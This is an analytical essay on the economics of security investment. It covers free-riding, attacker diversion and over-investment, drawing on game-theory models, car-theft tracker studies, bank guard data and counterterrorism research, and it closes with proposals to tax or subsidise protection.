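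Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, add a rule they call *weakest target*, under which the attacker breaks into the least protected member of a network and leaves the others unharmed. If several members are equally the least protected, he attacks all of them.

To compare the rules, take five firms that each lose 4 if an attack succeeds against them. Each can fully protect its own part of the system for 2, or partly protect it for proportionally less. The totals below add spending to expected losses:

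| Rule | What stops an attack | One owner | Separate firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | the average protection | everyone pays (10) | nobody pays (20) |
| Weakest link | the lowest protection | everyone pays (10) | any level, if all share it (10 to 20) |
| Best effort | the highest protection | one firm pays (2) | one firm pays (2) |
| Weakest target | the lowest protection, but only the weakest firm suffers | one firm stays open (4) | everyone pays (10) |

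Under total effort, a firm that pays 2 for protection lowers the attacker's chance of success by 20 percentage points. That saves the group 4 but the firm only 0.8, so no firm pays. Grossklags and colleagues show that, when firms have no other way to limit the damage, separate firms protect the system only if each one's expected loss exceeds N times the price, where N is the number of firms. A single owner of the whole system would protect it as soon as that loss exceeded the price.

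Under weakest link, a firm whose four partners have all paid would risk 4 to save 2, so it pays too. If one partner has paid nothing, the firm's own money would achieve nothing, so it doesn't pay either. Hirshleifer finds that users under-invest much less under this rule than under total effort, but the outcome in which everyone pays becomes fragile in a large group. Suppose a firm thinks each of the others has a 5 per cent chance of neglecting its part. With five firms, the other four all pay with probability 0.81, and paying is clearly worthwhile. With fifteen firms, the probability that the others all pay is 0.49, and the firm would spend 2 for an expected benefit of 1.95. Grossklags and colleagues make the stronger claim that in a large network, the slightest rumour that one member may drop out is enough to end protection altogether.

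Under best effort, one firm pays 2 to avoid losing 4, and the others pay nothing. Grossklags and colleagues conclude that this game has no equilibrium with protection, because everyone wants to stop paying once somebody else has paid. That argument rules out only the outcomes in which several firms pay. If exactly one pays, it would lose by stopping and no other firm would gain by joining in, so this is an equilibrium, and the difficulty is settling which firm pays. The firms under-invest when protection is more expensive. If it costs 10, no firm will buy it to save itself 4, and the five of them lose 20. Hirshleifer finds that users under-invest most under this rule.

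Firms may all stay unprotected when a breach at the weakest firm harms everyone (a "weakest link" system), but they race to full protection when it harms only that firm (a "weakest target" system), as they do with private systems. A single owner of all five firms would instead leave one unprotected and give the other four just enough protection that the attacker targets the unprotected one.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the three older rules on people who contributed in turn. As the theory predicts, free riding was lowest under weakest link and highest under best effort. Taking turns probably helped under weakest link, since Varian shows that if one user goes first, knowing that the other will match its effort, only the best of the many equilibria survives. Users who can't see one another's spending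 don't get this benefit.

### Backups and bills

Grossklags and colleagues also let firms insure themselves by reducing the damage from a breach rather than its probability. Their main example is keeping backups. A backup benefits only the firm that owns it, so other firms can't free-ride on it, and this can lead firms to buy backups instead of protecting the system they share. Under total effort, if a complete backup costs 3, each firm buys one because it stands to lose 4. The five firms spend 15 on backups when they could have protected the system for 10.

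When the attacker hits the weakest target, cheap backups reduce the cost of the firms' race to out-protect each other but still leave a lot of waste. If a backup costs 1, no firm will pay more than 1 for protection. In equilibrium, each firm buys a backup with probability 0.29 and otherwise chooses its protection level at random. The group's expected cost falls from 10 to 5. A single owner of all the firms would need only one backup, for the firm she leaves unprotected, so her cost would fall from 4 to 1.

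So far each unit of protection has had the same price. Varian instead assumes diminishing returns, and separate users then do pay for some protection under total effort. Suppose each 1 anyone spends on the shared system divides the chance of a breach by about 2.7, and a breach again costs every firm 4.

| Number of firms | Spending if separate | Chance of breach | Total cost | Spending by one owner | Chance of breach | Total cost |
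|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 6.39 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 4.00 |
| 20 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 21.39 | 4.38 | 0.01 | 5.38 |

The separate firms stop spending at 1.39 because spending another 1 would save any one of them less than 1. Adding fifteen firms makes a breach four times as harmful but gives no firm a reason to spend more.

Identical firms can split the 1.39 in any way. If one of them stands to lose 5 instead of 4, it spends 1.61 and the others spend nothing. Varian finds that, in general, the user with the most to lose relative to its costs pays for everything, even if another user could do the same work more cheaply. The outcome can be worse when users decide in turn, because the first can spend nothing and leave the others to pay.

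One remedy is to charge a firm for its neighbours' losses. If one of the five firms must pay a fine of 16 after a breach, equal to the other four firms' combined losses, it has 20 at stake and spends 3.00, as a single owner would. Varian recommends fining whichever user can protect the system most cheaply. Fining one user doesn't work under weakest link, where every user has to do its part, so Varian proposes a negligence rule for that case. A court sets a standard of care, and anyone who falls below it pays for the others' losses. If everybody else meets the standard, each user does best by meeting it too.

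### Pooling threat signals

Firms can also share information about attackers. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, argues that they spend too little on this and too much on their own defences. The argument starts with one defender and one attacker who both invest in AI. The attacker's investment makes his attacks more potent, and it also makes the defender's tools less effective, for example because he learns to evade her detection software. The chance of a breach is

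b₀h / (b₀h + (1 − b₀)(1 + δds)).

Here b₀ is the chance of a breach before either side invests, d is the defender's investment and s measures the threat signals her tools can use. As the attacker invests, his potency, h, rises from 1 and the effectiveness of her defence, δ, falls. Bono's term for the share of effectiveness she loses is the *adversarial discount*.

Suppose b₀ is 0.5, δ starts at 1, and the attacker can make an investment that doubles h and halves δ. Against a defender who has spent nothing, the investment raises his chance of success from 0.50 to 0.67. If her spending has brought ds to 3, it raises his chance from 0.20 to 0.44. He gains more against the defended system because she has more defence for him to erode. Her spending still lowers his chance of success, but also gives him a stronger reason to invest.

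Bono then gives the defender N attack surfaces, meaning separate places where an attacker can get in. Her analysts can process only so much information, so in the main case each surface gets 1/N of their attention. What they learn at one surface may help at the others, to a degree γ between 0 and 1. Each surface then has an effective signal of

(s/N)(1 + γ(N − 1)).

With ten surfaces and γ = 0, each surface gets a tenth of s. Raising γ to 0.1 nearly doubles that amount, and at γ = 1 every surface gets the full s, however many there are. Bono concludes that full sharing removes the attacker's advantage from having more places to attack.

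This is true of the effect of another unit of defence at each surface relative to another unit of attack, but the overall risk still rises with the number of surfaces. In the example, before the attacker invests, the chance of a breach at one surface is 0.20. With ten surfaces and full sharing, the chance is the same at each, so the attacker gets in somewhere with probability 0.89.

A firm can connect the signals from its own surfaces, but it can't see a campaign that touches many firms unless they pool what they know. Bono expects firms to underfund this pool, because each contribution helps every member while the contributor gets only its share of the benefit, and to overspend on private defence, because it diverts attacks to other firms. A planner would shift money from private defence to the pool.

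Bono doesn't derive this claim in a model with several defenders, and says so. The model also leaves out the cost of connecting signals, so it can't show how large the pool should be. Bono calls private defence a zero-sum contest, but in the one-defender model it makes a breach less likely. Firms that spend more may therefore be preventing some breaches as well as diverting attacks to other firms.

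Pooled signals also have limits. If an attacker compromises a supplier, as happened with the software company SolarWinds, the breach automatically reaches the supplier's customers. Bono notes that pooled signals can help customers detect what the attacker does next, but can't stop the compromise itself.

### One attack on five firms

An example with five firms can test whether the two errors occur together. Each firm has a private system like those in the earlier example, where a breach costs the owner 3 and full protection costs 1. The firms also share a facility. A breach there costs each firm 4, or 20 in total, and hardening the facility completely costs 10. For now, it can only be hardened completely or not at all. The attacker strikes once, at the target where he expects to do the most total damage.

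If no firm pays to harden the shared facility, the attacker strikes it. He would do so even if every private system were unprotected, so private protection is useless and no firm buys any. The firms under-invest in the shared facility without over-investing in their own systems, and they lose 20.

No firm would harden the facility alone, because it would pay 10 to save itself 4. The firms might still do it together if each promised 2 and the project needed every contribution, because each would then pay 2 to avoid losing 4. As in the weakest-link case, each has to trust the others to pay.

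Suppose they succeed, or a regulator makes them do it. The attacker turns to the private systems, and the firms race to full protection:

| Facility | Private systems | Spending | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| hardened | fully protected | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| hardened | open | 10 | 3 | 13 |

Hardening is worth its price, but it saves the firms 5 when they could have saved 7. Correcting the under-investment has caused the over-investment. The two errors don't occur at the same time here, because there is only one attack and it always goes to an open facility if there is one.

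If the firms can partly harden the facility at a proportional cost, they should stop short of full protection. At a protection level of 0.85, hardening costs 8.5 and the expected damage from an attack on the facility is 3, the same as from an attack on an unprotected private system. Each firm then needs only a tiny amount of private protection to keep the attacker targeting the facility, so the total cost, including expected damage, is about 11.5. Full hardening would raise the total to 15, because the attacker would turn to the private systems and the firms would again compete to protect theirs.

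### When both errors occur together

When two attackers have different aims, separate firms can spend too little on the shared facility and too much on their private systems. Suppose one attacker wants only the facility and the other wants only a private system. The firms leave the facility open and lose 20, and they spend 5 protecting their private systems against the other attacker, for a total cost of 25. A single owner would harden the facility and accept the private loss, for a total cost of 13.

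Giving the original attacker a second strike doesn't have the same effect. The separate firms' total is again 25, but their only error is leaving the shared facility open. If it were hardened, both strikes would fall on private systems, and a single owner would then fully protect those too, as in the earlier example with two strikes.

Separate firms can protect the shared facility too little and their private systems too much even when there is only one attack, if they don't know what the attacker wants. Suppose he wants only the facility with probability 0.6 and only a private system otherwise. The firms again leave the facility open and fully protect their private systems, at an expected total cost of 17. A single owner would fully protect the facility and leave the private systems open, at an expected total cost of 11.2. In this example, both errors occur whenever the probability that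 he wants the facility is between one half and two thirds.

The errors can also coincide when the shared defence isn't itself a target, as may be the case with a pool of threat signals. If firms underfund the pool, the attacker still strikes their private systems, so they have a reason to outdo one another's defences. *The Interplay Between Preemptive and Defensive Counterterrorism Measures* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2009) presents the closest formal model, in which two countries face the same terrorist group. The countries first decide how much to spend on pre-emption, such as destroying training camps or freezing assets, which reduces the threat to both. Each then chooses its own defences, which in the basic model only divert attacks to the other country.

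Let T be the total damage that remains after pre-emption. If the countries are identical and care only about damage at home, the formulas imply that each spends T/4 on defence. Their efforts cancel out, so each still suffers T/2, and all the defence spending is wasted. Reducing T by 1 through pre-emption saves each country 0.75 (0.5 in damage and 0.25 in defence), but neither counts the other's savings, so they buy too little pre-emption. The threat stays larger than it should be, which makes them spend even more on defence.

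For example, let the damage start at 20, and let each 1 spent on pre-emption cut it by a factor of about 2.7:

| How the countries decide | Pre-emption | Defence | Remaining damage | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separately on both | 2.71 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 4.71 |
| jointly on pre-emption only | 3.40 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 4.40 |
| jointly on both | 3.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

When defenders decide separately, they make both of the errors Bono describes. If they can cooperate only on pre-emption, they should buy more of it than they would under full cooperation, because a smaller threat also leaves them less to compete over.

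Arce and Sandler (2005), in *Counterterrorism*, likewise find that governments tend to favour defence over action against the terrorists, although they would be better off if they favoured action. But shared action doesn't always reduce the threat. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, report that attacks on American and British interests rose sharply for three months after the 1986 US raid on Libya, which used British airbases.

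Here too, private over-investment can become under-investment when damage spreads between defenders. Sandler and Siqueira (2006), in *Global terrorism*, find that countries spend too much on deterring attacks when they can suffer damage only at home, and too little when terrorism also threatens their people and property abroad. In their model, countries usually spend too little on pre-emption. If the same is true of firms, a firm that loses heavily from breaches at its competitors has less reason to overspend on its own defences, but it may still leave the shared pool for others to fund.

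## Do real attackers move on to weaker targets?

Diversion leads defenders to over-invest only if the attacker can see how well each target is protected, would rather attack another target than give up, and cannot strike them all. The example of the two shops assumed all three conditions. Most of the evidence on real attackers concerns car thieves, bank robbers and terrorists, and it supports some of these conditions better than others.

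### Iron bars and hidden safes

*Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (Shavell 1991) compares precautions that a thief can see from the street, such as iron bars on the windows, with those he can't, such as a safe. The model has many identical households and thieves. A household that spends x on precautions loses s(x) if a thief gets in, and s falls as x rises. Thieves enter more houses when there is more to take. The chance that a thief enters any given house is p.

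In this model, precautions divert thieves who can see them and have two other benefits. The first is theft reduction, which means that a thief who gets in takes less. The second is deterrence, which Shavell uses more broadly than the earlier models do, to mean any fall in the total amount of theft. When every household takes more precautions, thieves earn less from theft, so they steal less. A household acting alone ignores deterrence, because one house among thousands hardly affects what thieves can earn.

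Each household goes on spending until another dollar brings a benefit of exactly one dollar. The benefits that count depend on who decides and what the thief can see:

| Who decides | Benefits that count | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| one household, hidden precautions | theft reduction | −p s′(x) = 1 |
| one household, visible precautions | theft reduction and diversion | −p s′(x) + k s(x) = 1 |
| all households together | theft reduction and deterrence | −p s′(x) − p′(x) s(x) = 1 |

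Here s′ and p′ are rates of change, and k is the rate at which a household's own chance of theft falls as it outspends its neighbours. Households that hide their precautions always spend less than they would if they decided together. If precautions are visible, households overspend when diversion is stronger than deterrence and underspend when it is weaker.

Suppose that with no precautions each house has a 10 per cent chance of a theft and a thief takes $10,000. Each $100 of precautions divides what he takes by about 2.7, and the number of thefts falls in the same proportion. If every household spends another $10, both the number of thefts and the amount taken in each fall by about 10 per cent. Shavell's conditions then give these results per household:

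| Fall in a household's own risk if it alone spends $10 more | Spending | Expected theft | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (hidden precautions) | $115 | $100 | $215 |
| 5% | $135 | $67 | $202 |
| 10% | $150 | $50 | $200 |
| 39% | $205 | $17 | $221 |
| 86% | $267 | $5 | $272 |

The joint optimum is $150. Households that decide separately reach it only if thieves react as strongly to a $10 difference between two houses as to $10 of extra spending by everybody. If thieves react more strongly to the difference, the households over-invest.

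Shavell assumes that thieves judge a house's precautions with some error. If they made no errors, a house even slightly better protected than its neighbours would divert every thief, and the only possible equilibrium would have no theft, as with the two perfect locks. Diversion grows without limit as the error shrinks and vanishes as the error becomes large. Hotte and Van Ypersele use a different model in *Individual Protection Against Property Crime* and reach a firmer conclusion. In their model, visible protection always harms other people on balance.

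Owners who have paid for hidden protection have a reason to reveal it. Shavell's example is a sticker on a car window that names the alarm inside. The sticker diverts thieves as long as people without the alarm can't get one. So hidden protection may not stay hidden unless something stops owners from advertising it.

Shavell's benchmark for society as a whole counts only the precautions and the thieves' effort as waste. It leaves out the stolen goods because the thief gains what the victim loses. The best level of spending is then always lower than the level the victims would choose together ($115 instead of $150 in the example). This benchmark suits burglary better than bombing, because nobody gains what a bombing victim loses.

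### A tracker that thieves could not see

*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) studied Lojack, a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car. When an owner reports a theft, the police switch the transmitter on and follow its signal. Nothing on the outside of the car shows that it has Lojack, so thieves can't tell which cars to avoid.

According to *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides about the study, the data cover 57 American cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994. The company needed each local police force's help, so it entered one market at a time, starting in Massachusetts in 1986. Ayres and Levitt could therefore compare places that already had the tracker with places that didn't.

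NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports that every three trackers in a central city prevented about one car theft a year. This is a large effect for a device that was in only about 2 per cent of cars five years after its arrival. Part of the explanation is that a tracked car can lead the police to a "chop shop", a workshop that takes stolen cars apart for resale. If 3 per cent of cars have trackers and a shop handles 50 stolen cars a year, the chance that at least one has a tracker is 78 per cent. With 100 cars, it is 95 per cent. In Los Angeles alone, the police used the system to break up 53 chop shops.

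Thefts also fell in the rest of each state, though less sharply, and the rates of other crimes hardly changed. If the thieves had moved to the suburbs or taken up burglary, those figures should have risen. The thieves might still have gone to another state. Thefts may also have fallen because thieves were in prison, rather than because they were deterred, since police made arrests three times as often when the stolen car had a tracker.

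The tracker raises the chance of getting a stolen car back from roughly 60 per cent to 95 per cent and cuts the average loss from about $4,000 to $1,000, but it doesn't make its owner's car any less likely to be stolen. Ayres and Levitt estimate that the owner gets less than a tenth of the total benefit. In high-crime areas, the benefit to society of one more tracker was up to 15 times its cost, so the owner's share was less than 1.5 times the cost. Owners with theft insurance gained even less, because the insurer bears most of the loss. Owners therefore bought too few trackers, as Shavell's model predicts for hidden precautions.

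The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. After the tracker arrived, car theft rates fell by 50 per cent in Boston, 35 per cent in Newark and almost 20 per cent in Los Angeles and Long Beach, but crime was also changing quickly in these years for other reasons. The cities that got the tracker started with more theft, about 18 cars a year per 1,000 residents compared with 12 in the whole sample, so their rates had further to fall even without it.

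### A tracker that thieves could identify

In Mexico, Ford put the same device in every new car of certain models sold in four states, at no charge to the buyer, and its dealers advertised this. The tracker was still hidden, but thieves could work out from the model which cars had it. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 to study how thieves responded.

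A study like this can't simply compare protected states with unprotected ones. If thieves move from the first group to the second, the comparison counts the thefts they commit there as evidence that the tracker works even better. Gonzalez-Navarro therefore compared each group of cars with its own earlier record, allowing for trends in each state. His estimates, with approximate 95 per cent intervals calculated from his standard errors, are:

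| Group of cars | Thefts a year before | Change in thefts a year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| models with trackers, in the four states | 247 | −119 | −123 to −115 |
| same models, in other states | 42 | +22 | +12 to +32 |
| other models, in the four states | 3,873 | −298 | −761 to +165 |
| other models, in other states | 824 | +42 | −54 to +138 |

Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48 per cent. Thefts of the same models in states without the programme rose by 52 per cent, which offset 18 per cent of the fall. The increase came mainly from states within 320 kilometres of the programme, where thefts of these models rose by 156 per cent. Gonzalez-Navarro suggests that the thieves were supplying a market for parts, so other models were poor substitutes.

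The 18 per cent covers only one route by which thefts could move. The estimates for unprotected models in the same states are too imprecise to rule out either a shift of all 119 thefts to those models or a large fall in thefts of them. An earlier version of the research, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), concluded that thefts in neighbouring states had replaced most of the averted ones. The later version still found that some thieves moved, but its estimate of how many was different.

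After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the recovery service, and only 60 per cent did. Thieves couldn't tell who had stopped paying. Thefts were 51 per cent lower in a car's first year and 44 per cent lower in its second, so owners who let the service lapse seem to have kept most of the protection. They were free-riding on owners of the same model who still paid, much as other drivers did in Boston.

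The evidence from the two countries supports the idea that visibility determines whether protection helps or harms the neighbours. But the countries also differ in other ways, including their police and their markets for stolen cars, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of visibility.

### Does the attacker switch or stop?

An owner benefits equally whether a deterred burglar goes home or goes next door. The baker's first lock cost $600 and removed an expected loss of $5,000. Suppose the burglar sees the lock and tries the tailor's shop with probability σ, and otherwise goes home. The tailor's expected loss is then $5,000 + $5,000σ, and the street's total cost is $5,600 + $5,000σ, compared with $10,000 when neither shop had a lock. The lock makes the street worse off only if σ is above 0.88.

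The same reasoning gives a general rule for one owner's decision when the others' protection is fixed and a breach costs every owner the same. If a precaution costs x and removes an expected loss of L, the owner buys it when x is less than L. The group gains only when x is less than (1 − σ)L. An owner therefore buys something the group would be better off without when

(1 − σ)L < x < L.

If 18 per cent of the averted attacks go elsewhere, a precaution is worthwhile for its owner but not for the group only when it costs between 82 and 100 per cent of what it saves the owner. If half go elsewhere, the range is 50 to 100 per cent. Protection can therefore benefit the group even when it diverts some attacks, and a cheap lock can do so even when most burglars move on to other houses.

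When a bank branch in Italy hires a guard, robbers seem to move to an unguarded branch nearby about half the time. *The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement* (Maheshri and Mastrobuoni, 2019) uses a census of Italian bank branches from 2000 to 2009, which records each branch's location, its robberies and the dates when it hired or dismissed guards. The average branch faced a 7 per cent chance of an attempted robbery each year. Hiring a guard cut the chance of a robbery by 35 to 40 per cent, but robberies at nearby branches without guards rose by more than half of that reduction. Branches with guards saw no increase.

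Since robbers move only to unguarded branches, each new guard makes it more dangerous to be without one. Suppose that two neighbouring branches each face an 8 per cent chance of a robbery, which would cost $500,000. A guard costs $20,000 and lowers the chance at his own branch to 5 per cent, while half the reduction moves to the neighbour if it has no guard. The expected costs are:

| Guards | First branch | Second branch | Total |
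|---|---|---|---|
| neither branch | $40,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| first branch only | $45,000 | $47,500 | $92,500 |
| both branches | $45,000 | $45,000 | $90,000 |

If neither branch has a guard, neither gains by hiring one. If both have guards, neither gains by dismissing its own, because its costs would rise to $47,500. The branches can therefore get stuck paying for two guards when they would be better off with none. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni show that in larger markets the number of guards in equilibrium may also be too low, so we can't tell from a measured harm to the neighbours whether there are too many guards or too few.

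Other researchers have found little displacement. After terrorists attacked the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in July 1994, the police guarded every Jewish institution in the city around the clock. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) compared car thefts before and after. The police had placed the guards for reasons unrelated to car theft, so a change in thefts is easier to attribute to the guards. Thefts fell on the guarded blocks, by 75 per cent according to Gonzalez-Navarro, but the guards had no appreciable effect outside a narrow area.

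This is reasonable evidence that the thieves didn't just move nearby, but weaker evidence that they stopped stealing. If 100 displaced thefts spread over 1,000 blocks, each block gets a tenth of an extra theft on average, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni report that a later re-examination of the data found some signs of displacement but too few observations for a firm conclusion. They also cite two surveys of criminology that found little displacement and more cases in which nearby areas became safer. They warn that researchers may have searched in the wrong places because they can't observe which targets criminals regard as alternatives.

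Terrorists can switch to a different kind of attack as well as a different place. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied this switching using quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They predicted the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of all types, then estimated how those numbers shifted when a policy began. After American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats became less common, but kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which terrorists held hostages inside a building became more common. Fortifying embassies had a similar effect in the long run, reducing sieges but increasing assassinations.

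In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders explains this by comparing terrorist groups to businesses that economise on scarce resources. When one type of attack requires more resources, they do more of another. The theory fits the pattern, though the fall in diplomatic incidents shows that some attacks decline together. A policy can also coincide with other changes in world politics, and this kind of time series has no comparison group of terrorists who didn't face metal detectors. In a summary of a systematic review, Public Safety Canada reports almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. It accepts that metal detectors reduce hijackings and treats the shift to other attacks as a possibility.

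Even if the estimates are right, they show attackers switching from hijackings to kidnappings, assassinations and sieges, not from one airport to another. Whoever paid for the detectors had no reason to consider the harm to the new victims. But those victims couldn't respond by buying better detectors, so the shift need not lead near-identical defenders to keep trying to outspend one another.

### An attacker who can strike everyone

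A car thief can drive only one car at a time, so protecting one car can send him to another. An attacker who can strike every target doesn't have to choose among them, so protecting one affects whether he succeeds there but doesn't send him elsewhere.

Diversion fades as the attacker strikes more targets. In the earlier model with n identical defenders, full protection costs each defender c and a successful attack costs the owner v. Suppose the attacker now strikes the m weakest targets instead of one. If m is less than n, defenders still race to full protection whenever v is at least c, as they did with two strikes. A single owner of all n targets would compare the total cost of protection, nc, with the total loss from the attacks, mv. Separate defenders therefore over-invest when v is at least c but less than nc/m, a range that shrinks as m approaches n.

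With five defenders, v = 1.2 and c = 1, the totals are:

| Targets struck | Separate defenders | Single owner | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.2 | 4.17 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.4 | 2.08 |
| 3 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.8 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The defenders spend the same amount in every row, but their spending becomes less wasteful because there is more loss to prevent. When the attacker strikes all five, each defender compares its own loss with its own cost, as a single owner would for each target.

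If a breach also harms other defenders, and the attacker does not move on to weaker targets, defenders still have a reason to spend too little but no longer have one to spend too much. Suppose five defenders each have one target, which costs 1 to protect. The attacker strikes every target, and each breach costs the target's owner 0.8 and the other defenders another 0.8 in total. No defender will pay 1 to save itself 0.8, so together they lose 8. A single owner of all five targets would protect them for 5.

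Some computer attacks already come close to this case. For example, when one organisation patched its systems against the WannaCry ransomware, that didn't divert the attack to another organisation. But an attacker who can break into a thousand systems may have only enough people to search ten of them for something worth stealing, so he has to choose which ones to search. If a system's protection slows that search, it can still divert him to another system.

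AI tools that reduce the human work in an attack could either strengthen diversion or eliminate it. An attacker who spends less work on each attack has less reason to give up when he meets a strong defence, so he is more likely to try somebody else. But if attacks take so little work that he can strike nearly everyone, diversion disappears. This depends on the share of targets he can reach, m/n, so an attacker who can strike ten times as many targets is no closer to striking them all if there are also ten times as many to choose from. The evidence from car theft and bank robbery can't settle which effect is stronger, because those crimes take up a criminal's time and an automated attack may not.

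### When diversion is wasteful

A study can show that thieves move to other targets without showing that anyone spent too much on protection. In Gonzalez-Navarro's study of Mexico, car buyers didn't pay for the tracker or choose how strong it was, and Ford charged the same price in states without the programme, so owners weren't competing to be better protected than each other. To show over-investment, researchers would have to measure the cost of protection and its effect on everyone's losses, then compare actual spending with the level that would be best for all defenders together.

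Few of the theft studies have all of these, and those that weigh costs against benefits often point to under-investment. The American tracker is the clearest example. Field, an economist of crime at the British Home Office, also thought cars in general had too little security. Car theft cost the United States about $6 billion in 1985, or $45 per car per year, so Field calculated that it would be worth building a few hundred dollars of security into each car. Over ten years, $45 a year is $450, so the claim depends on the security lasting and stopping most thefts. Owners had little reason to pay for it because insurers and the government bore most of the cost of a theft. Insurance can therefore lead to under-investment even when protection is visible and thieves move on to other targets.

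Visible protection can be worth its price even when it diverts attackers to other targets. *Alarming Behavior*, a dissertation on burglar alarms, finds that the risk to homes without alarms rises measurably when other homes install them, but concludes that the alarms' overall effect on society is probably positive.

The Italian bank guards come closest to a measured case of over-investment. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni used their estimates of displacement to simulate local banking markets and found that guards were unlikely to be worth their cost to society in most of the country. In some densely populated cities, however, requiring a guard at every branch might be worthwhile, since robbers would then have no unguarded branch nearby. These results depend on the estimated displacement holding when many branches change their guards at once. The researchers also found that large banks could reduce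 their own robberies by moving guards between branches, so some of the waste came from individual banks' own decisions rather than from competition between banks.

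## What could correct the over-investment?

When defenders over-invest because each wants the attacker to choose someone else, an obvious correction is to tax defence. Bachrach, Draief and Goyal argue for such a tax in *Contagion and Observability In Security Domains* (2016, first presented in 2013). Models of contagious attacks usually lead to the opposite recommendation, subsidising protection, but they leave out an attacker who can see the defences.

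### A tax on protection

The game has two defenders, each with 1 to lose. In the simplest version, a defender who spends s stops an attack with probability s/(1 + s), so spending 1 stops it half the time. The attacker sees what both have spent and strikes the weaker one. If the attack succeeds, it may spread to the other defender, whose own protection may still stop it.

Unless an attack is certain to spread, no fixed pair of spending levels is an equilibrium, because each defender would want to spend slightly more than the other. They therefore choose their levels at random, as in Lee's game. When attacks never spread, each spends 0.67 on average. Together they spend 1.33 and still expect to lose 0.67, so their total cost is 2, the full value of what they were protecting. A single owner of both targets would spend nothing and lose 1.

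The price of anarchy, measured as a ratio of costs, is therefore 2. Bachrach and colleagues call it unbounded because they use a ratio of payoffs, and the defenders' equilibrium payoff is zero. They also give the jointly optimal spending in this example as about 0.6. That looks like a sign error, since their equation has a negative solution here and their theorem puts the optimum at zero.

The paper doesn't calculate the effect of a tax, but it is easy to derive from the equilibrium condition. A tax that doubles the price of protection cuts spending on protection from 1.33 to 0.58 and raises the expected loss from 0.67 to 0.83. The total cost, excluding the tax itself, falls from 2 to 1.42. If the tax makes protection five times as expensive, the total falls to 1.15. No tax brings it down to 1, because a tiny upgrade still diverts the whole attack. The defenders gain nothing unless they get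 the revenue back, because protection, tax and losses still cost each of them 1 on average.

A tax can also fail to reduce investment at all. The five defenders with v = 3 and c = 1 buy full protection at any price up to 3, so a tax that doubles the price raises money without changing how much protection they buy.

The case for a tax requires an attacker who sees the defences and targets only one defender. It is weaker if a successful attack is certain to spread from one defender to the other. A defender whose neighbour has no protection then gains nothing by diverting the attack, because it arrives anyway. Spending nothing therefore becomes an equilibrium. The joint optimum is about 0.17 each, so defenders who settle at zero under-invest, and a tax does not help them. With a 99 per cent chance of spread, they can still get stuck at zero if the smallest upgrade on sale costs more than about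 7 per cent of what each has at stake.

Bachrach and colleagues also give an example in which each defender can buy zero, one or two units of protection. Their payoffs imply that spread is certain, yet the defenders can still over-invest when protection is cheap. If the neighbour has some protection, diverting the attack there is worthwhile, because the neighbour may stop it before it spreads:

| Price per unit | Joint optimum, units each | Separate defenders, units each |
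|---|---|---|
| below 0.15 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.15 to 0.21 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.21 to 0.28 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 0.28 to 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 to 0.63 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| above 0.63 | 0 | 0 |

A tax of 0.11 per unit brings both defenders to the joint optimum when the price of protection is 0.18, but at a price of 0.55 the same tax stops both from buying any, when each should buy one unit.

### Two groups that look the same to a regulator

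Suppose a regulator can see how much defenders spend but not how much a breach at one would harm the others. De Witte and colleagues' model of shared documents shows how badly this can go. With five parties and both cost parameters equal to 1, a little more protection benefits the party that buys it at a rate of

0.2 + (1 − q)D(5 − D)/5,

where D is the expected number of documents on each party's computer. The product D(5 − D) is 4 when D is 1 and also when D is 4. In both cases the private benefit is 0.2 + 0.8(1 − q) and the marginal cost is q, so the parties choose a protection level of 0.56. But the joint optimum is 0.2 when D is 1 and 0.8 when D is 4.

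At a level of 0.2, the private benefit is 0.84 and the marginal cost is 0.20. A tax of 0.64 per unit of protection removes the difference, so the parties stop there. At a level of 0.8, the private benefit is only 0.36 and the marginal cost is 0.80, so the parties need a subsidy of 0.44. The total costs below leave out the tax and subsidy payments:

| Documents per party (D) | No policy | Tax of 0.64 | Subsidy of 0.44 |
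|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 3.30 | 2.40 |

A regulator who misjudges D therefore taxes a group that needs a subsidy, or the reverse, and the harm is greater than the benefit the right policy would have brought. If D is either 1 or 4, the tax is better than doing nothing only if the regulator is at least 70 per cent sure that D is 1. The subsidy is better than doing nothing only if the regulator is at least about 80 per cent sure that D is 4. If the two values are equally likely, the best single policy is a tax of 0.10, which saves less than 0.01 on average.

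The payments are also large compared with what the parties spend on protection. At D = 1, each party pays 0.13 in tax on protection that costs it 0.02. At D = 4, each receives 0.35 for protection that costs it 0.32.

The regulator may get its information from a firm that sells protection, and *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) raises the possibility that such a firm will exaggerate the chance of contagion. The paper models only random attacks and leaves the effect of this exaggeration as an open question. With a strategic attacker, it could persuade a regulator to subsidise defenders who already spend too much.

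### Joint defence and honest reports

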